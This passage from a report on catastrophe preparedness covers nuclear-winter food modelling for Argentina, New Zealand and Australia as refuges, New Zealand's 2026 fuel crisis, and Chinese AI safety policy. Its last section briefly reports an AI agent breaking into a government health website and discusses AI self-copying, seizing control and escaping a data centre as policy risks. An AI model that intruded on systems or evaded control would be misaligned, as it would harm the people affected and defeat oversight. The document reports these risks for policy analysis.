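| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Five million tonnes of soot would cut the calories from the world's main crops by 7%, 47 million tonnes by up to half, and 150 million tonnes by about 90%. Even a 7% drop would be larger than any since the UN's records began in 1961.

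The last column depends a lot on what people do. The Rutgers team assumed that all food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to livestock. It also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to live on and gives the rest nothing. Assuming no trade raises the estimate, while assuming such efficient rationing lowers it.

Researchers at Penn State used a different crop model and found that world maize production could fall by up to 80%, according to ScienceBlog's *What Happens to Our Food If the Bombs Drop?* This somewhat supports the Rutgers results, though most work on harvests relies on the same few climate simulations.

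### The dispute over soot

The biggest disagreement is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expects fires to produce and spread less soot than the Rutgers team expects. In 2018 the Los Alamos team judged that a limited war between India and Pakistan would be highly unlikely to cool the world significantly.

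The Rutgers and Los Alamos teams both cite large forest fires as evidence for their views. Smoke from huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it and stayed there for months, much as the Rutgers team's models predict. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. Forest fires also can't show how well a modern city burns, which is the main point in dispute.

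Other scientists have found it hard to check the Los Alamos results because the data and code are not easily available. Critics of the Rutgers group say its assumptions are too pessimistic. The National Academies did not side with either group. They found that nobody has good maps of how much burnable material cities contain, and that it is unclear how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. They want several teams to run the same scenarios on different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

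The National Academies also suggest a smaller scenario for a large-scale war than the Rutgers team's, with 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400. If soot scaled with the number of warheads, the war would produce about 68 million tonnes, or less if many of the warheads hit missile silos instead of cities. Even so, 68 million tonnes is more than the 47 million that leave 2.5 billion people without food in the Rutgers model. The 150-million-tonne case is therefore best treated as a near-worst case, useful for testing food plans.

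Experts still disagree widely about how many people a nuclear war would kill. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for an October lecture at Stanford by Brian Toon of the Rutgers-led team, reports estimates ranging from no one to everyone on Earth.

### ALLFED and its resilient foods

ALLFED is legally based in the United States, but its best-known researcher, the engineer David Denkenberger, works at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to Grilo (2023), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could greatly mitigate global famine*, ALLFED has members on every continent except Antarctica. It focuses on events that could cut households' food supply by 5% or more, and writes both academic papers and response plans for governments.

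The quickest way to get more food in a famine is to stop using crops for animal feed and fuel. In the worst case, that would not be enough worldwide. Farms now produce about 5,600 kilocalories per person per day, counting animal feed and biofuel crops. In the third year of a severe nuclear winter, they would produce about 1,200, while a person needs about 2,100. Resilient foods would have to make up the difference. *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options.

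The simplest option is to move crops. Farmers would plant potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and northern varieties of maize closer to the equator, where it would still be warm enough to grow them. They would have to start in the first season to be ready for the coldest years. Seed supply would limit planting, because farmers in northern Argentina, for example, would need maize seed shipped from Canada. The Penn State team therefore wants countries to put together "agricultural resilience kits" of fast-growing, cold-tolerant seeds.

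Simple greenhouses, little more than plastic film over a frame, keep crops warmer but can't give them more light. ORCG and ALLFED suggest that Argentina could expand its greenhouses from 6,500 hectares to 2.3 million in two years. Builders would have to add the country's current greenhouse area every two days. With film 0.15 millimetres thick, the roofs alone would take around 3 million tonnes of plastic.

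Seaweed grows fast, and the sea cools less than the land. The cooling surface also mixes more with the water below, which brings up nutrients. One model by ALLFED researchers and others suggests that new farms in the tropics could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months, though much of it would have to go to animals and biofuel because people can eat only a limited amount of seaweed. The farms would need enormous amounts of rope. Argentina would start from almost nothing. Even at its peak in the 1960s and 1970s, its seaweed industry produced just over 30,000 wet tonnes a year, which would give each Argentine today less than one kilocalorie a day.

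Factories could make two other foods that need no sunlight. Wood, straw and maize stalks contain cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people can't digest. Enzymes can break it into ordinary sugar, and paper mills and breweries already have some of the necessary equipment. Other factories could feed natural gas to bacteria and dry them into a protein-rich powder. Neither process depends on the weather, but both need electricity, spare parts and skilled staff. In ALLFED's model of Argentina, the two foods together add only about 200 kilocalories per person per day, from the 15th month to the 35th.

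In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled all these foods together, again with 150 million tonnes of soot. They concluded that preventing a global famine is plausible if food trade continues and countries adopt resilient foods on a massive scale, but unlikely if trade breaks down.

### The study of Argentina

ORCG and ALLFED then studied what one country could do. They chose Argentina because it grows far more food than it needs and lies in the southern temperate zone, where the cooling would be milder. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues entered the Rutgers team's yield losses for 150 million tonnes of soot into ALLFED's model of the food system, which tracks calories month by month and allocates stored and new food to save as many lives as possible.

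Argentina now produces about 28,000 kilocalories per person per day, more than 13 times what its people need. Most of this is maize, soybeans and wheat for animals, fuel and export. In the model, only about 4,800 kilocalories remain after feed becomes meat and crops become biofuel, partly because a cow eats many more calories than its meat provides.

In the modelled nuclear winter, crop yields fall by roughly 70%. If Argentina carries on producing meat and biofuel, with about half as much animal feed, its people have about 1,500 kilocalories each a day, or 71% of their needs. The model then adds measures in stages, starting with people eating the crops that now go to animals and biofuel plants. Later stages add cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, factory-made foods and greenhouses, and expand cropland from 37 million to 72 million hectares over three years.

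| Situation | Kilocalories per person per day | Balance against a need of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today, after meat and biofuel production | 4,800 | +2,700 |
| Nuclear winter, meat and biofuel production continue | 1,500 | −600 |
| Nuclear winter, people eat feed and biofuel crops | 7,800 | +5,700 |
| Nuclear winter, all measures | 14,000 | +11,900 |

For a population of 46 million, a shortage of 600 kilocalories per person equals the entire food needs of 13 million people. A surplus of 5,700 per person would feed another 125 million people, and a surplus of 11,900 about 260 million. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues write that exports could save almost 300 million people from famine, but that figure seems to include Argentina's own population.

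The first big gain requires no new kind of food and comes entirely from people eating the crops directly. If 28% of the normal harvest survives, it provides about 7,800 (28,000 × 0.28). Most of the second gain comes from extra land. Expanding from 37 million to 72 million hectares would raise the total to about 15,000 if the new fields were as productive as the old ones, which is more than the model's final result. Much of the new land is now pasture and would probably yield less. If the new land yielded half as much as the old, the total would be about 11,500, still more than five times what the country needs. The study is therefore better evidence for eating animal feed and ploughing up pasture than for seaweed or factory-made food.

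The famine that the plan would prevent may also be less likely than it sounds, because it happens only if ranchers keep feeding grain to cattle while people starve. In the Rutgers model, 1.2 million Argentines starve if livestock farming continues as normal, and none do if people eat half the feed. In ORCG's own 2023 report, Argentina just about met its needs without changes to farming. When crops failed in New England in 1816, after the Tambora eruption, farmers sold their animals because they could not feed them. High grain prices might make farmers give up cattle without a government plan, though poor families would still need help to buy the grain.

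### What the plan depends on

A working economy matters more than any particular food. Argentina used 5 million tonnes of fertiliser in 2020 but made only 2.3 million. ORCG's 2023 report proposes getting more phosphate from Peru and more nitrogen from Brazil and the United States, but the United States would have just fought a nuclear war. Some modellers think that losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly on top of the damage from the cold. A full 70% cut would reduce the 7,800 kilocalories to 2,340. If households then wasted a fifth of their food, about the present world average, they would eat roughly 1,900, which is below the minimum even after Argentina gave up meat and biofuel.

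This combination is pessimistic because stunted crops need less fertiliser and hungry people waste less food. Argentina also has its own oil and gas, so its tractors would be less likely to stop than those of most countries. But Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues did not model damage to industry, which they leave for future work.

Seed is another constraint. Planting another 35 million hectares of wheat, at about 120 kilograms of seed per hectare, would take 4.2 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of a normal Argentine wheat harvest. The government would have to keep that grain away from hungry people, and much of it might be the wrong variety for a colder climate.

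In the model, everyone also gets an equal share of food, which would take a very capable government to achieve. Argentina's provinces have their own constitutions and disaster laws, so a national rationing plan might work in some and fail in others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems and overwhelm governments when people need them most. Argentina would probably be far from the explosions, but it would face the collapse of its export markets and perhaps large numbers of refugees.

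Argentina also might not export its surplus. In 2006, when there was no famine, its government banned most beef exports for months to keep domestic prices down. A frightened government could easily do the same with grain, although it would have a strong reason to keep exporting because it would need to trade food for fertiliser and machinery. An agreement with Brazil and Chile before a disaster would make exports more likely and would cost very little.

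Nobody has tested any of these plans at full scale. Researchers have not calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, so the harvest estimates could be wrong in either direction. In early 2026, Penn State and ALLFED were still growing crops in chambers that imitate those conditions. Field trials would be a sensible next step, and a government could pay one paper mill to switch to making sugar for a month. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets made from resilient foods, but these too depend on how well trade and industry keep working.

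### Billions of deaths without extinction

ALLFED's work has closer ties to the core than most work in Latin America. Jehn and colleagues date the field's research on food security to 2015 and think the field's founding texts directly inspired it. Even so, this research fits awkwardly with the core's priorities. The worst Rutgers scenario still leaves food for about 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in 1850, and *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

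For a longtermist, the importance of preventing famine depends largely on whether it could cause a lasting collapse. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear famine that kills billions, and a 1% chance that such a famine permanently ends technical civilisation. The existential risk is then 0.1%, the same as Ord's estimate for nuclear war. It would match his 10% estimate for AI only if such a famine were certain to cause permanent collapse.

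Supporters of food research can reply that money goes further there because so few people work on it. On these numbers, a programme that cut that 0.1% by a tenth would do as much good as one that cut the AI risk by a thousandth. They also think that 1% may be too low. Starving countries might fight over the remaining food, some of them with nuclear weapons. The people who knew how to run power stations or make medicines might die, and survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the people who first industrialised. *Alternative foods as a solution to global food supply catastrophes* describes such foods as possibly the only way to prevent massive famine and keep civilisation going. These are reasonable worries, but nobody has good evidence of how likely a permanent collapse would be.

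Preparing for a nuclear winter could also make leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war. That would be a serious objection to a food plan for Russia or the United States, but a much weaker one to a plan for Argentina, which has no nuclear weapons and would suffer from a war it had no part in starting.

If the plan for Argentina works, it weakens the longtermist case for feeding everyone else. A well-fed Argentina, with 46 million people, universities and its own oil, could probably rebuild a technical civilisation, and so could Australia, which also does well in the Rutgers model. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might therefore pay to keep a few such countries running and see much less value in the exports. Those exports could feed 260 million people, which is the best reason to fund the work if the priority is people alive today.

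## Island refuges and national resilience in New Zealand and Australia

Australia and New Zealand grow far more food than they eat and are far from most of the likely nuclear targets, so they are obvious places for a technical civilisation to survive. Matt Boyd, who founded the consultancy Adapt Research, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, began before Covid-19 by asking which islands could save humanity from extinction. Much of their recent work is on the more immediate problem of how New Zealand would cope if ships stopped bringing diesel.

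### What a refuge is for

A refuge is a place that people prepare so that they and technical civilisation can survive there if the rest of the world collapses. Writers on the subject often confuse two purposes a refuge can serve, saving humanity and saving a particular country. Humanity needs only one group of survivors, anywhere on Earth, that is large and skilled enough to rebuild, whereas saving a country means keeping its own people alive.

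Suppose three islands each have a 50% chance of surviving a plague that kills everyone else, and that their fates are independent. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but a New Zealander's chance is 50%. If New Zealand raises its own chance to 60%, its people's chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points and humanity's by only 2.5. Preparing a fourth island with a 50% chance would instead raise humanity's chance by about 6 points without changing New Zealand's. A donor worried about extinction might therefore pay for the fourth island, while a New Zealand government would spend the money at home.

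The two purposes can also conflict at the border. During Covid-19, New Zealand limited how many citizens could come home to the number of places in quarantine hotels, and in 2022 the High Court found that the system had wrongly kept some of them out. A government protecting its own people has to respect their right to return, but if the country were humanity's last refuge from a virus that killed nearly everyone, it would have to turn them away.

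### Ranking the islands

In 2019 Boyd and Wilson ranked 20 island states as potential refuges by population, location, resources and society. They considered only states with more than 250,000 people, because larger populations are more likely to be able to restart global civilisation. Australia came first, thanks to its huge surplus of food and energy, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. According to the University of Otago, Boyd's worst case was the release of several engineered pandemic organisms at once. Wilson compared a refuge to an insurance policy, which has to be taken out before it is needed.

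Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, turned the ranking into an index from 0 to 1 that combines 14 measures. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

An index like this has to put measures with different units on one scale. The usual way is to give the worst country 0 and the best country 1 on each measure:

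score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

For example, if food production ranges from 500 to 12,500 kilocalories per person per day, a country that produces 9,500 scores 0.75. The researchers then average the scores, with or without weights.

Averaging can hide a fatal weakness. An island that scored 0.75 on 13 measures and 0.05 on fuel would average 0.70. It would rank above an island that scored 0.65 on everything, even though it might be unable to harvest its crops. Multiplying the 14 scores together and taking the 14th root would penalise the low fuel score more heavily, and the first island would drop to 0.62, below the second. Even this method assumes that strong schools can partly make up for having almost no diesel. Boyd and Wilson do discuss the weaknesses of the best candidates, and a ranking is still useful for deciding which places are worth preparing,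 though it can't show that any of them is ready.

### Food in a nuclear winter

Boyd and Wilson next looked at nuclear winter. They applied the crop losses modelled by the Rutgers-led team to estimates of each island state's food production. An island passed if it could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, enough for people to keep their weight. In the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of the 38 islands passed. The table gives the preprint's figures for those five and for two that failed. The published version revised some numbers but kept the conclusions.

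| Island state | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | With 27 million tonnes of soot | With 150 million tonnes | Extra people it could feed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
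| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 | 44 million too few |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 | 61 million too few |

These figures account for the cold but not for farmers running out of fuel. New Zealand's dairy exports alone would cover 142% of its people's calories in the worst case, but someone has to collect the milk, dry it or keep it cold, and drive it to the cities.

Boyd and Wilson also compared the islands on 13 measures of how well a society might hold together, and Australia again came first. Several of these measures reflect normal conditions. For example, they judged communications by the share of people who use the internet, which doesn't measure whether the network would survive the loss of undersea cables. New Zealand's energy self-sufficiency is 76%, but the country imports all its refined fuel.

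The study of New Zealand made Boyd and Wilson more pessimistic about refuges. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson replied that without trade, fuel would run out and machines would fail for lack of parts that nobody in the country makes. Each failure would cause others, and the country might regress to farming at an 18th-century level. The survivors would keep the species going but might never restart industry. Boyd and Wilson added that earlier work on refuges, including their own, may not have emphasized trade enough.

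Nobody has modelled how far such a decline would go. It might stop well short of the 18th century, since New Zealand had railways and hydroelectric dams a century ago with fewer than 1.5 million people. But the country imported much of that machinery too.

### The 2026 review

*No place to hide?* (Florian Jehn and others, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to find the safest places. It reviews 152 documents, 75 selected from a literature search and 77 recommended by specialists. It covers nuclear war, asteroids and comets, large volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics. It does not cover loss of control over AI, which the field's core ranks first and against which distance would offer little protection.

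The review groups these hazards by whether they cut sunlight, destroy infrastructure or spread disease. It finds that no place can resist all of them, because what helps against one often hurts against another. Remoteness makes it easier to keep out a disease but harder to get help when the power grid fails. A large industrial base could switch to making food after a loss of sunlight, but it depends more on computers. Small farms that use little fuel or fertiliser would keep going after an infrastructure collapse, though they produce less food to begin with. Jehn thinks a single ranking of places is impossible, since people would have to agree on how much low inequality is worth compared with a fertiliser factory.

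Jehn and colleagues nevertheless call Australia plausibly the most resilient place on Earth. The documents they reviewed mention it more often than any other country, and it is the only one named directly for all three kinds of damage. But the number of mentions partly reflects where researchers have looked, and the review included factors that were mentioned only once. Boyd also co-wrote the review, so it does not independently confirm the earlier rankings. The New Daily's *The safest place on Earth in a global catastrophe* (2026) reports that New Zealand's weak points include active volcanoes and a small industrial base, and that Switzerland, Japan and Argentina also did well.

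The review's best data come from Covid-19. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though they generally scored worse on an index of health security. Countries and territories that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000 in 2020 and 2021, compared with 166.5 for the rest. The negative figure means fewer people died than normal, probably because the measures also stopped influenza.

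Some of the difference may be due to the kind of government that chooses and can carry out such a strategy. But in a later analysis, described in Boyd's *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk* (2026), the length of border controls mattered most for islands. An older case also suggests that border controls matter. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa, roughly 100 kilometres away, kept the disease out and had no deaths.

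A virus that could end civilisation would be much harder to keep out than Covid-19. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners about three weeks after finding its first case of Covid-19, and it could act this late because the virus killed few of the people it infected. It also had to hold out only until vaccines arrived from abroad.

### From rankings to a plan for New Zealand

Boyd, Wilson and others set up the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat) with philanthropic money. Boyd also runs a registered charity called Islands for the Future of Humanity. The charity's name reflects the original aim of using islands to preserve humanity, but NZCat works on protecting New Zealand itself. Its 2023 report used the slogan "solve for nuclear war, solve for all". A nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere could stop trade, cut harvests and disable satellites, so a country that was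 ready for one would also be ready for a volcanic winter or a severe solar storm. The slogan fits pandemics less well, because measures such as diesel reserves don't prevent infection.

In their *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues separate infrastructure that people need to survive, such as water and food transport, from infrastructure that is merely critical. They also want the country to build up resources it lacks, such as biofuel plants, coastal shipping and seed stocks. Ships could carry food between the two main islands and along the coast using less fuel than lorries. Boyd and Wilson suggest making vaccines with Australia, although a vaccine plant would not supply insulin or antibiotics.

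Their food study examined Palmerston North, a city of average size by world standards. Gardens and parks could feed about 20% of its people, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Growing for our own needs*. The rest could be fed from a ring of farmland less than a kilometre wide around the city, with 9% of that land growing crops for biodiesel to run the farm machinery.

The plan would be harder to carry out in Auckland, which has nearly 20 times as many people. If a city's area and its need for farmland both grow in proportion to its population, the width of the ring grows with the square root of the population, so Auckland's would be about four times as wide. Much of the area around Auckland is sea, so the farms would have to extend even further. Four or five kilometres is still a short trip for a lorry, which supports the main recommendation, that councils should prevent building on good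 soil near cities.

Boyd and Wilson's political proposals are about how governments choose what to prepare for. New Zealand's public risk register lists 14 hazards and 11 security threats. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, praise officials for publishing it but point out that it gives no likelihoods, scenarios or plans, and mentions liquid fuel in only a single phrase. They propose adding a National Vulnerability Register, listing what the country can't do without, whatever the cause of the failure, and a National Mitigation Register, listing possible remedies and their costs.

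Grouping hazards by their consequences can change which remedies look worthwhile. Suppose five unrelated hazards each have a 1% chance a year of stopping fuel imports. A reserve that costs $30 million a year would prevent $1 billion of damage whenever imports stopped. Against any one hazard, the reserve is worth $10 million a year, so five officials who each considered a single hazard would all reject it. Together, the hazards have about a 4.9% chance a year of stopping imports, which makes the reserve worth about $49 million a year.

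Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, also want a Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk to check whether the country is prepared, not only whether it coped with the last crisis. New Zealand already has a parliamentary commissioner for the environment, who can investigate and criticise but not give orders. A risk commissioner with similar powers could embarrass a minister who failed to buy diesel, but could not order the purchase.

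### The Hormuz fuel crisis

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped soon afterward. New Zealand's only refinery, at Marsden Point, had closed in 2022, and the country now buys most of its fuel from Asian refineries. In 2024, its four main suppliers got almost 80% of their imported crude oil from countries around the Persian Gulf.

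In 2023, Boyd and Wilson called liquid fuel the country's most critical weakness, and NZCat's second most urgent recommendation was a new national fuel plan. Boyd and Wilson also estimated that the country's stored fuel could last about 160 days if the government rationed it severely and supplied only essential services. The government published a fuel security plan in November 2025, three months before the war.

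In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd said that the foreign ministry, MFAT, had "modelled this exact scenario" in July 2025. That is an exaggeration. MFAT's *NZ economy not immune to conflict in the Middle East* (2025) predicted that closing the Strait of Hormuz would raise oil prices, hurt exports and weaken the New Zealand dollar. It did not cover the effects of a fuel shortage in New Zealand, which worries Boyd and Wilson most.

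New Zealand counted 49 days' worth of petrol and 54 of diesel in its stocks on 1 March, but RNZ (2026) reported that 22 days' worth of the petrol and more than half of the diesel were still at sea. An economist told the broadcaster that the stocks on shore would last roughly a month with rationing. This is compatible with the 160-day estimate if essential services use only about a sixth of the fuel the country normally uses.

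Petrol reached NZ$3 a litre within days, and some filling stations ran out. In March, officials advised ministers that they probably had three to four weeks before they needed to decide on the strongest measures, and that they should rely on prices to manage demand until then, according to *Options for mitigating fuel shortages* (2026), a briefing from the business ministry, MBIE. The first stage of the government's response was monitoring and voluntary savings, according to investingLive's *New Zealand prepares fuel contingency plan as Hormuz risks threaten supply*.

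New Zealand had no national fuel shortage. Six to seven weeks into the crisis, Envisory's *Fuel supply disruption*, a scenario analysis for the government, found no physical disruption to supply so far, so filling stations probably ran out because drivers rushed to fill up. On 3 May the country had 49.3 days of petrol and 47.7 of diesel, according to EMA's *Fuel Supply*, a business association's guide for its members, so stocks had barely changed. The war still did economic damage. MFAT's *The Iran conflict* records that exports to Gulf countries in March and April were about 37% lower than a year earlier.

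Boyd and Wilson were right that New Zealand depended on a distant strait for fuel and had prepared late. We can't judge from the crisis whether they are right about collapse, because New Zealand could still buy fuel at higher prices, while after a nuclear war there might be nobody to buy from.

The government's main response was to pay up to NZ$21.6 million to refurbish two tanks at Marsden Point. Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026) reported their opening in July. They hold about 90 million litres of diesel, enough for nine days of normal use or nearly eight weeks if only essential services could use it. Officials had investigated extra diesel storage in 2022, but nothing came of it, according to *Fuel Framework* (2026), a review by the law firm Buddle Findlay.

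The reserve is also temporary. In October the government extended the agreement to August 2027, after which the fuel company Z Energy will gradually absorb any unused diesel into its ordinary stock, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026). Importers must hold 21 days of diesel, and Carbon News reported early in the crisis that this would rise to 28 days only in July 2028. Unless the government extends the agreement again or raises the requirement sooner, the country will be less well protected for most of a year between those two dates.

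### The Emergency Management Act 2026

New Zealand replaced its main disaster law in the same year. The Emergency Management Act 2026 became law on 2 September, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Emergency Management Bill (No 2)* (2026). An inquiry into the storms of 2023 led to the Act after finding that the old system could not cope with a major emergency in several regions at once.

New Zealand's emergency management law can cover global hazards but does little to make anyone prepare for them. Its list of example emergencies is not exhaustive, so a volcanic winter could qualify. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill recommended changing "epidemic" to "pandemic" in the examples and adding major transport accidents. Its commentary, the Governance and Administration Committee's *Emergency Management Bill (No 2)* (2026), doesn't discuss nuclear war or a long loss of trade.

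The national emergency plan can name a lead agency for each hazard, and if nobody has named one, the Director-General of Emergency Management takes charge during a national emergency. Someone would therefore be in charge from the first day of a sudden loss of sunlight, but they might have no plan to follow. Companies that supply electricity, transport, water and communications must keep working as fully as possible. People who commented on the bill wanted to add grocery distribution to the list. The committee declined because it expected shops to stay open if power and roads were working, and because the duties would cost companies money. Its decision is reasonable for an earthquake but less so for a catastrophe in which food or diesel is scarce.

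Boyd and Wilson did not get a catastrophic risk commissioner or a separate category for survival infrastructure. Their next opportunity is the national plan, which the government must revise within two years of the Act becoming law. A chapter in it on losing trade for a year would help their cause more than another example in the definition of an emergency.

### Australian groups

In Australia, the Commission for the Human Future, now called the Council for the Human Future, also wants governments to plan for catastrophe. It started in Canberra, chaired by John Hewson, a former leader of the Liberal Party. Its 2020 report listed ten threats, from water shortages and chemical pollution to nuclear weapons and uncontrolled technology, and counted humanity's failure to understand and prevent them as one of the ten. Like the Cascade Institute, the group argued that governments have to deal with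 these threats together. Its proposal for a world plan of action is hard to act on because no world government exists to carry it out.

Global Shield, an international advocacy organisation with an Australian branch, lobbies national governments to assess and prepare for catastrophic risks of all kinds. One model is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the American government to assess these risks. NZCat wants New Zealand to copy it. A similar Australian law would give officials a specific task and a deadline.

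Australia probably shares many of New Zealand's weaknesses. Jehn and colleagues note that Australia depends on trade for fuel, medicine and fertiliser. They suggest that both countries could store food and seeds for the rest of the world and coordinate the response to a catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson want the two to share ships and vaccine production. This would serve both purposes of a refuge, because Australia has the larger industrial base and New Zealand would be a second place for civilisation to survive.

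### Attack, refugees and prevention

A refuge might itself become a target in a war. Australia hosts American military facilities that an enemy might want to destroy, including Pine Gap, which helps the United States detect missile launches. New Zealand has banned nuclear weapons from its territory since 1987 and is a less obvious target. Australia's farms and cities are spread across a continent, so it could lose a remote base and still feed itself, but a strike on Sydney or the country's main ports would be more serious.

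Refugees are a harder problem, because the right policy depends on the catastrophe. In a famine, Australia could in theory feed 85 million more people, and refusing all refugees would be hard to defend. In a plague, one boat carrying infected people could destroy the refuge. Distance and lack of fuel would keep most people from reaching New Zealand, but not those from nearby Pacific islands, some of whom are New Zealand citizens. A government could at least decide in advance how to quarantine arrivals and how much food to send abroad.

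Refuges, like food plans, could also make people less careful about preventing a disaster. This is a bigger worry with rich people who have private bunkers, some of whom have influence over AI companies or governments, than with New Zealand's five million people, who would lose their trade and much of their way of life even if they survived. Jehn agrees that prevention is always better but argues that some catastrophes cannot currently be prevented.

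Engineered pandemics are the best reason for someone in Britain or the United States to pay for island refuges. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from them at about 1 in 30 over a century. If better preparation let one island survive and rebuild in a tenth of the cases that would otherwise end humanity's future, it would remove about 0.33 percentage points of risk, more than three times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. The tenth is a guess and may be too high, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone could choose a pathogen that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms, which would reach New Zealand before the country closed its airports.

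## AI risk as a matter of state in Asia and Australia

An AI system can reach Australia over the internet, though distance might protect the country from fallout or a plague. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government health website, and by November the government was promising a dedicated AI regulator. Charities and research institutes did most to warn of catastrophic AI risk in Britain and the United States, but governments have more influence on how people think about it in Australia and much of Asia. These governments weigh the risk of losing control of AI against public order, jobs and dependence on foreign technology.

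### What Chinese officials have written

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks governments to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also says all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The equal rights claim is probably aimed at American limits on chip exports, which Chinese officials see as an attempt to hold their country back.

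TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, gave a more detailed list of dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, released on 9 September 2024. The list includes the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and "attempting to seize control from humans", which is very close to what the field's core in Britain and the United States fears most. But TC260 put it under ethical risks, next to a warning that AI could unsettle the social order by changing attitudes to work, childbirth and education.

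Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, added a principle on preventing a loss of control that could threaten human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about such a loss of control and about abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to the content of information. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the official aim as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem" that benefits all of humanity.

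China's senior leaders have heard warnings about AI risk. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned that AI able to improve itself could escape control (Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai). Xi attended the conference for the first time in 2026. But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Short time horizons had the same effect in Costa Rica's five-year disaster plans.

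### China's binding rules and tests

China's binding AI rules mostly cover the content that AI systems produce for the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and block content that incites people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess the service's safety and register its algorithm, but it doesn't have to show that the model is unable to copy itself or resist shutdown.

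*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains how to test such services. It has been in effect since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of the harmless ones. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials rely on it when they decide whether to register a service.

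A 95% pass mark is much better suited to tests of censorship than to tests for loss of control. If a model answers one forbidden question in 20, censors can deal with those answers afterwards. A model that escaped its data centre in one attempt out of 20 would be more likely than not to have escaped by its 14th attempt, and there might then be no way to get it back.

China has tests for loss of control, but no law requires companies to pass them. On 10 February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its AI safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the benchmark now covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but does not mention any such test.

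Binding requirements could come next for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A Chinese report on agents proposes eight new standards, six of them within one or two years. It deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, but also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

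### Concordia AI, Zeng Yi and the national network

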